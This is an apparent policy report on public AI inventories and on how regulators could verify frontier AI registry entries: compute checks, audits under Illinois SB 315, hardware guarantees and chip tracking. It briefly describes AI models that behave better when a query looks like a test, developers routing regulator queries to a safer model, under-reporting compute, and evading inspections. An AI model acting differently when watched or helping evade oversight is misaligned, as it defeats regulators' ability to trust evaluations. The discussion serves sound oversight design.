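Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, under the Biden administration's broader test, they flagged 351, or 16.5%. In 2025 they also put 110 uses in a new category for uses presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out. Including these would bring the 2025 share to 15.4%. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process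 at all. It would, but that test would also bring in many trivial tools, and agencies would have to answer nine more questions about each.

Officials apply the current test for high-impact AI inconsistently. Brookings found that, within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement classified uses as not high-impact because their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection classified uses as high-impact even though it noted that their output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

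Wirtschafter also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Another eight uses gained the label in 2025. This suggests that most agencies carried over their earlier judgments, though the method misses any use that an agency renamed.

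Agencies have a reason to avoid labeling their AI high-impact. From 3 April 2026 they had to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it, unless they granted a waiver. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, mostly to add detail but in some cases to remove the label. Some of the removals may have been honest corrections. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It counted safeguards still "in process" as missing, which seems fair because the systems were already in use.

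### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain asks for more detailed records but covers fewer tools. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The team that runs a tool fills in a template with a short summary for general readers and details of the data, the model, human oversight and risks. After the team's department approves the record, the central government publishes it on GOV.UK. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and later extended it to certain other public bodies. The requirement is a government policy and is not set in statute.

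The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. Ministries, municipalities and police can all use the register. Each public body publishes its own entries on a national website, describing each algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and human involvement. The register also includes simpler algorithms that many people wouldn't call AI, which makes sense given its origin, because a simple scoring rule can do as much harm as a neural network.

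Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Officials compiled much of it from information the government already held or had released, such as impact assessments, answers to Parliament and responses to access-to-information requests. This approach lets a government start a register without waiting for every department to fill in a form. However, it misses any system that no earlier document mentioned, and some of the descriptions may be out of date.

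The EU's high-risk database will add another layer, since many public bodies will have to register their use of listed systems there.

### How complete the lists are

The most thorough American audit, the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers the early inventories. The office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses for the 2022 fiscal year. Only five gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing development stage, and two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

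GAO told all 15 agencies to fix their inventories. Homeland Security responded with its 2023 list, but GAO found that gaps remained. A later GAO report on generative AI relied on the uses that selected agencies had reported for 2023 and 2024. Both reports therefore depend mainly on what agencies chose to list. They are better evidence of the inventories' accuracy than of their completeness, since an auditor can spot a blank field on a form but not a system that an agency never reported.

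Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford searched public records in 2022 and found that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not published the inventory that the 2020 order required. Some of those agencies may have had no AI to list. The current rules require an agency without AI to tell OMB and post a notice on its website, so an agency that publishes neither an inventory nor a notice now breaks the rules.

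British records were slow to appear. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 by that January, almost a year after the standard became mandatory. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of the 87 public bodies that replied had deployed AI, and many of the others were testing or planning it. These figures don't show what share of records is missing, because the standard doesn't apply to every tool or every body. But large departments each run many systems, so 33 records seems too few.

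The Netherlands has the best evidence on how complete a register is, because its auditors made their own count. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using, testing or developing. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, about 22, were in the Algorithm Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. Registration was still voluntary and some systems were only experiments, so leaving a system out was not necessarily illegal, but the gap shows how little a voluntary register can capture. The true share may have been even lower, because the auditors also relied on organisations to report their own systems.

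In Canada, the communications scholar Joanna Redden and her colleagues built their own register from news reports, contracts and government documents. By 2024 they had found about 300 automated tools that public bodies had used or considered. The official collection of algorithmic impact assessments then held only a small fraction of that number, partly because fewer tools required an assessment. Redden's work shows that outsiders can find many of these tools without official help, at least where a government makes its purchases public.

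Even an accurate list can leave out the systems people most want to know about. *Dutch Comfort* (2021), by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, makes a similar criticism of the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers and warns of "ethics theater", in which a city shows off a few systems while more harmful uses of data in welfare continue. In a smaller case, FedScoop noticed that the Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition, which can analyse faces, but the next inventory did not. The FBI may have stopped using it, renamed it or withheld it. A permanent identification number for each use would help readers tell which, but in 2025 several departments, including State and Education, published none.

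### What the American inventories leave out

Agencies mostly report AI in ordinary office software as part of a short list. OMB lets them report 20 common uses of commercial products collectively, including drafting documents, generating code and managing cybersecurity controls. An agency reports "generating code" once, however many programmers do it. This is sensible, since thousands of similar entries would be of little use to readers. But federal employees are most likely to use frontier models for these common tasks. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Meanwhile, some agencies filed individual entries for R and Stata, which are ordinary statistical software. The collective list would be much more informative if agencies included the number of users and the name of the model, which would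 take little extra work.

Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless its purpose is to develop an application for the agency's use. The 2025 rules also require agencies to list research AI that already influences decisions about individuals or has an approved path into operations. An agency still wouldn't have to list a large model that a government scientist trained to study proteins. According to Brookings, the inventories also don't cover the AI that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency deployed across agencies in 2025.

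The exemption matters more because the government's biggest computers are in the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which companies and universities manage under contract. The legal definition of an agency in M-25-21 excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories that do defence research. The department must still report AI that a laboratory develops on its behalf for a particular use. But a training run that a laboratory carries out as research could fall outside the inventory under both the exemption and the definition of an agency.

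Publicly funded training can be very open. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a family of language models, with the weights and an account of the data and training methods. The largest model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The researchers chose to disclose more than any registry in force requires, so a funder that wanted the same from every project would have to make it a condition of the grant.

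Public supercomputing centres already allocate machine time to named projects, so they could report large training runs with little extra work for scientists. A project that receives one million node-hours on nodes that each perform 10^15 operations per second can use at most 10^15 × 3,600 × 10^6 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The centre could rule it out as a frontier project from the allocation alone, and send a form only to projects with far larger allocations. This wouldn't cover grants that researchers spend on commercial cloud services, so funders would need to ask those researchers about compute directly.

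Defence and intelligence are the largest omission. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory, and civilian agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. The Defense Department's exemption covers even the software that sorts its job applicants. The department must still publish any waivers of the safeguards in M-25-21, and only the intelligence agencies are exempt from that requirement.

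### The inventory for national security that lapsed

For a while, a separate rule covered part of this gap. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued by the Biden White House in October 2024, required agencies to make an annual list of their high-impact uses of AI in national security systems. They had to describe each use, its purpose and benefits, its risks, and how they managed those risks.

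The framework presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including real-time biometric tracking for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and designing sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Autonomous weapons came under a separate Defense Department directive. The inventory went to the president's national security adviser. Neither Congress nor the public had a right to see it, so it was a way for the White House to keep track of its own agencies. It listed uses rather than models, so a large model that an intelligence agency had trained but not yet used for anything risky could have stayed off it.

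President Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out Biden's memorandum, so the duty to keep the inventory almost certainly ended too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argues that the old policy burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors, though neither complaint is really about the inventory.

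The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should match the rules for civilian systems as far as appropriate. If officials followed those rules closely, they could restore an annual inventory and broaden it to include uses that aren't high-impact. But they could instead copy the civilian exemption for defence and intelligence, or ask only for a report on how quickly agencies are adopting AI. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain reporting duties that the public won't see. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

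### Ways to report secret work

Full public entries would be a bad idea for many military and intelligence systems. For example, an adversary who knew which sensors fed a targeting model could try to deceive it. This risk doesn't justify having no record, and governments have several ways to report these systems without publishing the details.

The simplest approach is a classified inventory with a public summary. Under the 2024 framework, oversight officials in each agency had to report on their work at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as possible, with a classified annex where necessary. But the agency decides what to classify, and will tend to classify too much. It would help to require certain facts in every public summary, such as whether the agency completed its inventory and who checked it.

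Agencies can also publish totals. The framework required the Defense Department and the intelligence community to publish how many waivers of its safeguards they had granted and how many were active. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked agencies for metrics on uses they didn't have to list individually. The rules for 2025 dropped this requirement but kept a version for waivers, so a civilian agency must still count a use it withholds if it has waived a safeguard for that use. American intelligence agencies already publish yearly statistics on some kinds of surveillance, so totals are compatible with secrecy. The public wouldn't learn what the systems do from a figure such as "31 high-impact uses and six waivers," but if the waivers rose to 20 the next year, journalists and legislators could ask why.

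Legislators can read the details themselves. In the United States, the intelligence and armed services committees already receive classified reports and can cut a programme's budget. But their members have little time and few staff who could judge a report on model training. The committees also depend on the agency to tell them which programmes exist.

Inspectors general work inside American departments, can obtain clearances, and can demand documents and interview staff, so one could compare an inventory with contracts, computing bills and the systems on an agency's network. Of the options here, only inspection tests whether an inventory is complete. Inspectors' independence is fragile in the United States, where President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. An inspector who reports to the legislature as well as the department would be harder to silence. The options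 work better together, because an inspector needs an inventory to check, and published totals are more credible if someone outside the programme has verified them.

### Whether the state should file its own form

All of these options concern how governments use AI. A registry of frontier development also raises the question of whether a government that trains a frontier model should report it as a company would.

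Governments get most of their advanced AI from companies. The White House says eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their systems on the military's classified networks. But NSPM-11 lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products don't meet their needs, and orders a plan for high-security computing facilities to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A government frontier model is therefore a realistic possibility.

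The release-based registry that McKernon and colleagues propose could miss such a model, because the military might never release it to the public. It could also miss a version that a company trains further for a classified customer. If the contract exempted that version from reporting, the company could do some of its most advanced work outside the registry, perhaps without intending to avoid it.

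The best argument for a common reporting duty is that the risks don't depend on who owns the data centre. A spy could steal weights from a government laboratory as well as from a company, and an unpredictable model is also unpredictable when soldiers use it. The register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens already includes government ones. A more practical argument is that companies would find it easier to accept quarterly questions about their plans if the department asking them answered the same questions.

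Government agencies keep secrets from one another, so the officials who forecast AI capabilities might have no idea what a military laboratory had trained. This weakens the objection defence officials would raise, that a registry exists to inform the government, which already knows what it is doing. NSPM-11 orders agencies to set up shared exchanges for data and models, which implies that they need to know more about each other's work. Running an exchange requires a catalogue, so some of the paperwork for a registry will exist anyway.

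A stronger objection is that putting military programmes and companies' secrets in one database would give foreign spies an attractive target. The government could avoid this by using one form but sending classified entries to a separate office, whose small, security-cleared staff would share only totals with the main registry. Enforcement is harder, because fining an agency only moves money within the government. Legislators could instead make funding for large training runs conditional on a filed entry signed by a named official.

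The reporting threshold should be the same for governments and companies. A government that required companies to report models trained with 10^26 FLOP but exempted its own would have trouble justifying the difference on safety grounds. Few public bodies could afford a training run of that size, so governments would have to file only a handful of entries.

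## How a regulator checks that a report is accurate

Officials who receive a completed form still have to check whether it is true. Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, thought a registry could help governments follow AI models as they change, but found it unclear what it should store and how anyone could verify it. Two months later, McKernon and colleagues proposed what to store, with their eleven groups of fields, but how to verify that information is a harder question.

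Reports are hard to check partly because companies keep changing the models and filters behind a product such as ChatGPT, so an entry that was accurate in March can be wrong by May even if nobody lied.

### Which fields an official can check

| Field | What an official can compare it with | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company registers, stock exchange filings, tax records | Owners who hide behind trusts or other people's names |
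| Training compute | Number of chips, hours, electricity, cloud bills | How efficiently the chips worked |
| Training data | The token count that the compute implies, samples of the data | Whether the developer also used other data |
| Evaluation results | The same test, repeated on the same model | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Security | Inspections, attempted break-ins | Weaknesses that nobody tried to exploit |
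| Intentions | What the company does later | Whether it changed its mind or never meant it |

An official can check most ownership claims without a site visit, but training data is much harder to verify. The compute figure implies an approximate number of tokens, but not what they were. The developer may hand over a harmless dataset after training the model on a different one. Researchers can sometimes infer from a model's answers whether it trained on a particular document, since models tend to predict text they trained on more accurately. This might confirm a suspicion about one document, but it won't identify everything the developer left out.

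Testers can disprove a developer's security claims by breaking in, but if they fail, they have shown only that they didn't find a way in with the time they had.

### Testing the compute figure

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the official also needs to know their utilisation, the share of their top speed that goes into useful training. At 40%, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and the run takes

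10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. With 25,000 chips, that is 116 days. If the developer had only 10,000 of these chips and claimed to have finished in 90 days, the report would have to be wrong, because the chips couldn't have reached 10^26 FLOP even at full speed.

A developer near a threshold has more reason to under-report its compute than to over-report it, and the check is weaker against under-reporting. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the same 69 million chip-hours fit any total from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The official can only confirm that the reported figure falls within this range, which includes the usual threshold. A developer whose chips ran at 42% would have used 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, but by claiming 36% it could report 9 × 10^25 and avoid registering. It would struggle to defend a figure of 3 × 10^25, which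 would mean it ran a very expensive cluster at 12%.

The official should also ask which number format the run used. Many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that reported the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run could make the run appear to use about half as much compute as it did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, although training runs commonly reach about 50%. The working paper, written for RAND, draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews.

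They also reverse the calculation to look for undeclared work on known chips. An inspector measures the total chip-hours and works out how many of them the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The inspector should assume high utilisation, because otherwise a company could finish the declared work faster than assumed and use the spare time for undeclared work. At 50% utilisation, a declared run of 10^26 FLOP accounts for about 56 million of the 69 million chip-hours, and the rest would be enough for another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the chips ran at 40%, the declared run used all the chip-hours, and the inspector has raised a false alarm.

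Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed figure on what similar clusters achieve in practice. Inspectors could also narrow the gap by helping a company become more efficient, although that would be an unusual role for a regulator.

Electricity use provides another check. If each of the 25,000 chips drew 700 watts, they would use about 49 gigawatt-hours over the 116 days, before cooling. An official could compare this with the meter readings, but estimating FLOP from electricity use is difficult because a chip's efficiency depends on the number format, how often it fetches data from memory, and the weather. Meta noticed that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

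Chips also repeat some operations during training, because recalculating a result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. A chip might run at 50% of its top speed but spend a fifth of its operations on repeats, so it does new work at only 40% of its top speed. Electricity use reflects both new and repeated operations, while the formula C = 6ND counts only the new ones. A statute would need to specify which total developers must report.

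### Outside records and internal documents

Third parties hold some of the evidence. Cloud providers generally bill by the chip-hour, so a developer that rents chips leaves a record with its provider. At $2 per chip-hour, the run above would cost about $139 million, which should appear in both companies' accounts. Officials can also ask whether a claim makes commercial sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

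These checks work less well for developers that own their data centres, because they don't receive an invoice for each run. Financial documents can also be forged, though the developer's accountants and engineers would have to give the same false account.

The next step is to demand internal documents. The most useful are those that engineers made for their own use during the run, such as configuration files, error and restart logs, and the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs. A company would struggle to fabricate four months of these afterwards without contradicting itself. A registry law should therefore require developers to keep them from the first day of training, even if officials rarely ask to see them.

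### Repeating the developer's tests

If a developer reports that its model scored 20% on a test of hacking ability, officials can run the test again, but first they need to know that they have the right model. The developer could give them an older version, or one with stronger safeguards than its customers get. Even with the right version, a public test may overstate the model's ability, because the questions and answers may have been in its training data. When researchers wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, some models' scores dropped sharply.

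Officials would therefore want to keep their questions secret, and the developer would want to protect its weights. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, is meant to satisfy both. Each side supplies encrypted data that only an agreed program can read, and the chip signs the result to show that this program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would stop a skilled attacker, but a domestic regulator could probably accept that risk more easily than a rival state could.

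Volkswagen's diesel cars show why repeating an official test may not be enough. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected a test from signs such as the speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

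The laboratory measurements of Volkswagen's diesel emissions were correct, and any official who repeated them would have got the same result, because software in the cars reduced emissions during tests. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board and found higher emissions, which they reported in 2014. Volkswagen offered a recall that didn't solve the problem. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

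An AI developer could cheat on a regulator's tests by using software that recognises the regulator's account, internet address or style of question and sends those requests to a more cautious model. A model might also learn to behave better when a question looks like a test, without anyone at the company intending it. Officials could reduce both risks by testing through ordinary customer accounts at random times and comparing the results with records of real use.

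Officials can check a report by posing as ordinary users only if the public can use the model. For a model used only inside a company, they would need logs of what it did for the company's staff, which is another reason to require developers to keep such logs.

### Independent audits in Illinois

A government that lacks the staff for these checks can make companies hire auditors. Illinois will do this under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, as the law firm Cooley points out in its client note *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

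The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

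The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it publishes under the act. The developer may require auditors to read this material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they will make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions later.

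The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also cover the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The audit covers only Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to follow a published safety framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about these matters. Illinois will also require a disclosure statement much like New York's, renewed every year from 2027, but that duty is in Section 18, so the auditor doesn't have to check the list of owners in the statement. The act doesn't require developers to report their training compute, so the auditor has no compute figure to check.

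An auditor can confirm that a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, as it promised in its framework, and that managers read the results before release. It is less clear that the auditor must also assess whether the test was any good. Cooley expects AI audits to verify that safety measures actually work, but the act mainly covers compliance and internal controls. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although frontier AI does not yet have standards as established as those for company accounts.

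The weakest part of the scheme is the state's access to the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify what it removes. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what it shows them. Another clause keeps any unredacted copy the state holds out of public records, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one, but the audit provisions don't entitle them to it.

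Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps" for regulators. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. Some developers will presumably route as much of the audit as they can through their lawyers.

The act gives auditors no deadline, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules require audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

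A registry could use the same model, except that auditors would check the figures in the entry as well as the company's procedures, and the registrar would receive the full report in confidence.

### Inspecting the site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries could check each other's AI programmes. It concludes that most of the technical methods would need years of research, but that physical access could often replace them. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes the chips. A domestic regulator could do this now if a legislature gave it the power to enter data centres.

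Counting the chips removes one unknown from the compute calculation. Inspectors could also pick a random week, take the list of large jobs that ran in it, and ask the engineers to explain each one. They would check whether the answers match the company's report and one another.

An inspection can also confirm what a group of chips can do. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer customers' questions mostly take in and send out text. A developer could give 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. If the developer declared that these chips only served customers, an inspector could check the network equipment without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing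 technology.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine technical and human checks in a framework for agreements between states. To check a developer fully, an official must confirm four things: that declared work happened as described, that it met the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues identify six sets of methods, which they call layers, and argue that each could in principle cover all four.

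| Layer | How it would work | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Basic features on sale, complete records only designed |
| Network taps | Devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips | Designed, with large engineering problems |
| Sensors and re-running | Meters track the chips' activity, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Partly tested in research, not at frontier scale |
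| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | In use in other fields |
| Interviews | Officials question staff and compare their answers | In use in other fields |
| Intelligence | Governments collect evidence without the company's help | In use between states |

A rational cheat will exploit the weakest check. If officials had a 90% chance of spotting a false description of a training run but only a 20% chance of spotting a second, undeclared run in the same building, the cheat would describe the first run honestly and hide the second. The chance of detection would then be about 20%, however good the other checks were.

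Adding layers helps because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they were independent, together they would have an 88% chance of exposing it. In practice they aren't fully independent, since a small group of loyal employees could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. But tampering with a meter or a chip requires people, and any of them might reveal it.

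The framework assumes that the cheater may be a government with the skills of an intelligence service. A company that lies to its own government is easier to catch, because officials can demand documents, search its offices and question its staff under oath. Most registries could therefore start with the human layers and the compute calculation, and add the unfinished technology if it proves reliable.

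### Re-running part of a training run

The most direct way to test a claim about training is to repeat some of the training. A developer normally saves snapshots of the model's weights during training, and it could send the regulator a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't disclose the weights, but it would no longer match if the developer later altered the snapshot.

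After a training run, the regulator picks random segments of it to check. For each segment, the developer supplies the snapshot from the start of that segment, the training data and the code. A trusted computer repeats the training, and the regulator compares the result with the next snapshot. If they roughly agree, the developer probably did what it claimed in that segment.

Re-running a sample of segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. If the developer of the 10^26 FLOP model saved 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots and the regulator re-ran 10 segments, that would take about 690,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, the regulator would have a 65% chance of picking at least one falsified segment. With 30 segments, the chance would be about 96%.

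Small falsifications are much harder to find. If only 1% of the segments were false, 10 checks would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and the regulator would have to repeat about a quarter of the run for a 95% chance. A developer might need only a little harmful data to plant a hidden backdoor in a model, so this method works better for checking the size of a run than for ruling out bad data.

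The two results also never match exactly, because training involves some randomness. The regulator therefore has to allow a margin that a cheat can exploit. A 2021 method of this kind, called proof-of-learning, was meant to ensure that faking the record would take as much computation as doing the training. Other researchers soon found ways to produce convincing fakes with much less.

A 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues is designed to prevent such fakes. It tests whether the model has memorised traces of its declared data, and it fixes the starting weights and the order of the data in advance. Fixing the starting weights makes it harder for a developer to hide part of the compute by starting from a model it has already trained in secret. According to Reuel and colleagues, the protocol's designers tested it only on language models and only against one kind of attack at a time. It also doesn't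 work when the developer can't know all the data beforehand, as in reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of frontier training.

Someone also has to provide the trusted computer. The developer would be handing over its weights, code and data, the most valuable things it owns. One proposal is a small data centre where the regulator controls the machines and the developer controls what leaves the building. Officials would leave with little more than a pass or fail result. Nobody had built such a centre for frontier models when Baker and colleagues listed it as an unfinished task.

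Regulators can prepare for this method before it is ready. Hashes take almost no computation to make during training, but a developer can't prove afterwards that it made them at the time. A registry that collected hashes now would let officials check today's claims when better methods are available.

### Guarantees built into hardware

The chips could also record their work. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make each chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. An official who trusted the chips could then read the compute total from the certificates instead of guessing the utilisation. A limited version of these certificates exists as open-source software, but a version that a developer couldn't switch off or edit exists only as a design.

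Chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million leading AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A separate device would avoid some of these problems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip and makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. In one version, the processor saves snapshots of the chip's memory so that an inspector can compare them with the declared job. A sealed enclosure protects the processor and the chip, and disables the chip if anyone tries to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024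 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie still called it a proposed technology.

The processor could also block work that the developer hadn't reported. This would turn a registry into a licensing system enforced by hardware, so a legislature that wanted only disclosure would have to explicitly prohibit such blocking.

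Officials would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and taking some of them apart. If a manufacturer slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^n.

The test has a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices are compromised, but only about a 10% chance if 100 are. It would probably expose a developer hiding a frontier training run, which would require thousands of compromised devices. But someone stealing a finished model might need to compromise only one device, which the test would probably miss.

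## How unreported AI activity is found

Every check in the last section starts from something officials already know about, such as a declared training run or a data centre they can visit. It is harder to check that a registry is complete than that its entries are accurate, because officials have to look for activity nobody has described to them. If they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked known facilities in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme. Their agency later began to weigh everything it knew about a country's nuclear abilities, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends a similarly broad approach for AI.

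Officials can look for training runs that a registered developer left out by counting the hours used on its known chips. If a developer never registered, they have no known chips to check, so they have to look for signs of large-scale AI development in chip sales, buildings, electricity use, cloud accounts, staff and published models.

### Whose help officials need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by whose cooperation they need and gives an example of how to evade each.

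| Help needed | Methods | Ways to evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspect | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Build underground, keep the team small, put the data centre inside a power plant, use older or locally made chips, buy through shell companies |
| Access from the suspect | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hide hardware, doctor logs, move the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer |
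| Cooperation from chipmakers | Chips that reveal their location or report forbidden uses | Tamper with the chip, fake its location, split the training |

The paper assumes that the suspect is a foreign government. A domestic regulator is better placed to find unreported activity, because a legislature can give it access to customs files, electricity bills and buildings without the developer's consent. But the regulator still has to know which organisations to investigate. Moving the work to an unregistered organisation is therefore a serious problem for a registry, and it takes no technical skill.

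### Following the chips

Chip sales are the best place to start because few companies make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. A registrar with the chipmakers' sales records could list everyone who had bought enough chips to train a frontier model, cross off the registered developers and write to the rest. Most of those would be cloud companies or other businesses with a good explanation.

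Officials would also need to account for chips already sold. Aarne and Petrie think a census could cover most of them fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own the vast majority. Public estimates partly support this. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work could trace all but roughly a million.

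That million is a rough ceiling on how many chips someone could be hiding. Many probably belong to small companies that have nothing to hide. But a million chips like those in the last section's example, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch placed only 15% of them in particular facilities, though it looked only for large, visible facilities.

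Smuggling makes records of chip sales less reliable. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over nearly three years. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server company. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers reached China by the same route with false paperwork.

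*5G CATS* (2026), which collects these cases, also cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or fewer if the smugglers charged a premium. A cluster of 33,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three months. In the criminal cases, investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the shipments months or years later. By then, a developer could have trained several models.

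Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to track chips after the sale. In the low-tech version, owners declare the data centres that house their chips, inspectors visit and look for a random sample of them, and a registry records every change of owner or location. They thought governments could set up the registry itself in under a year.

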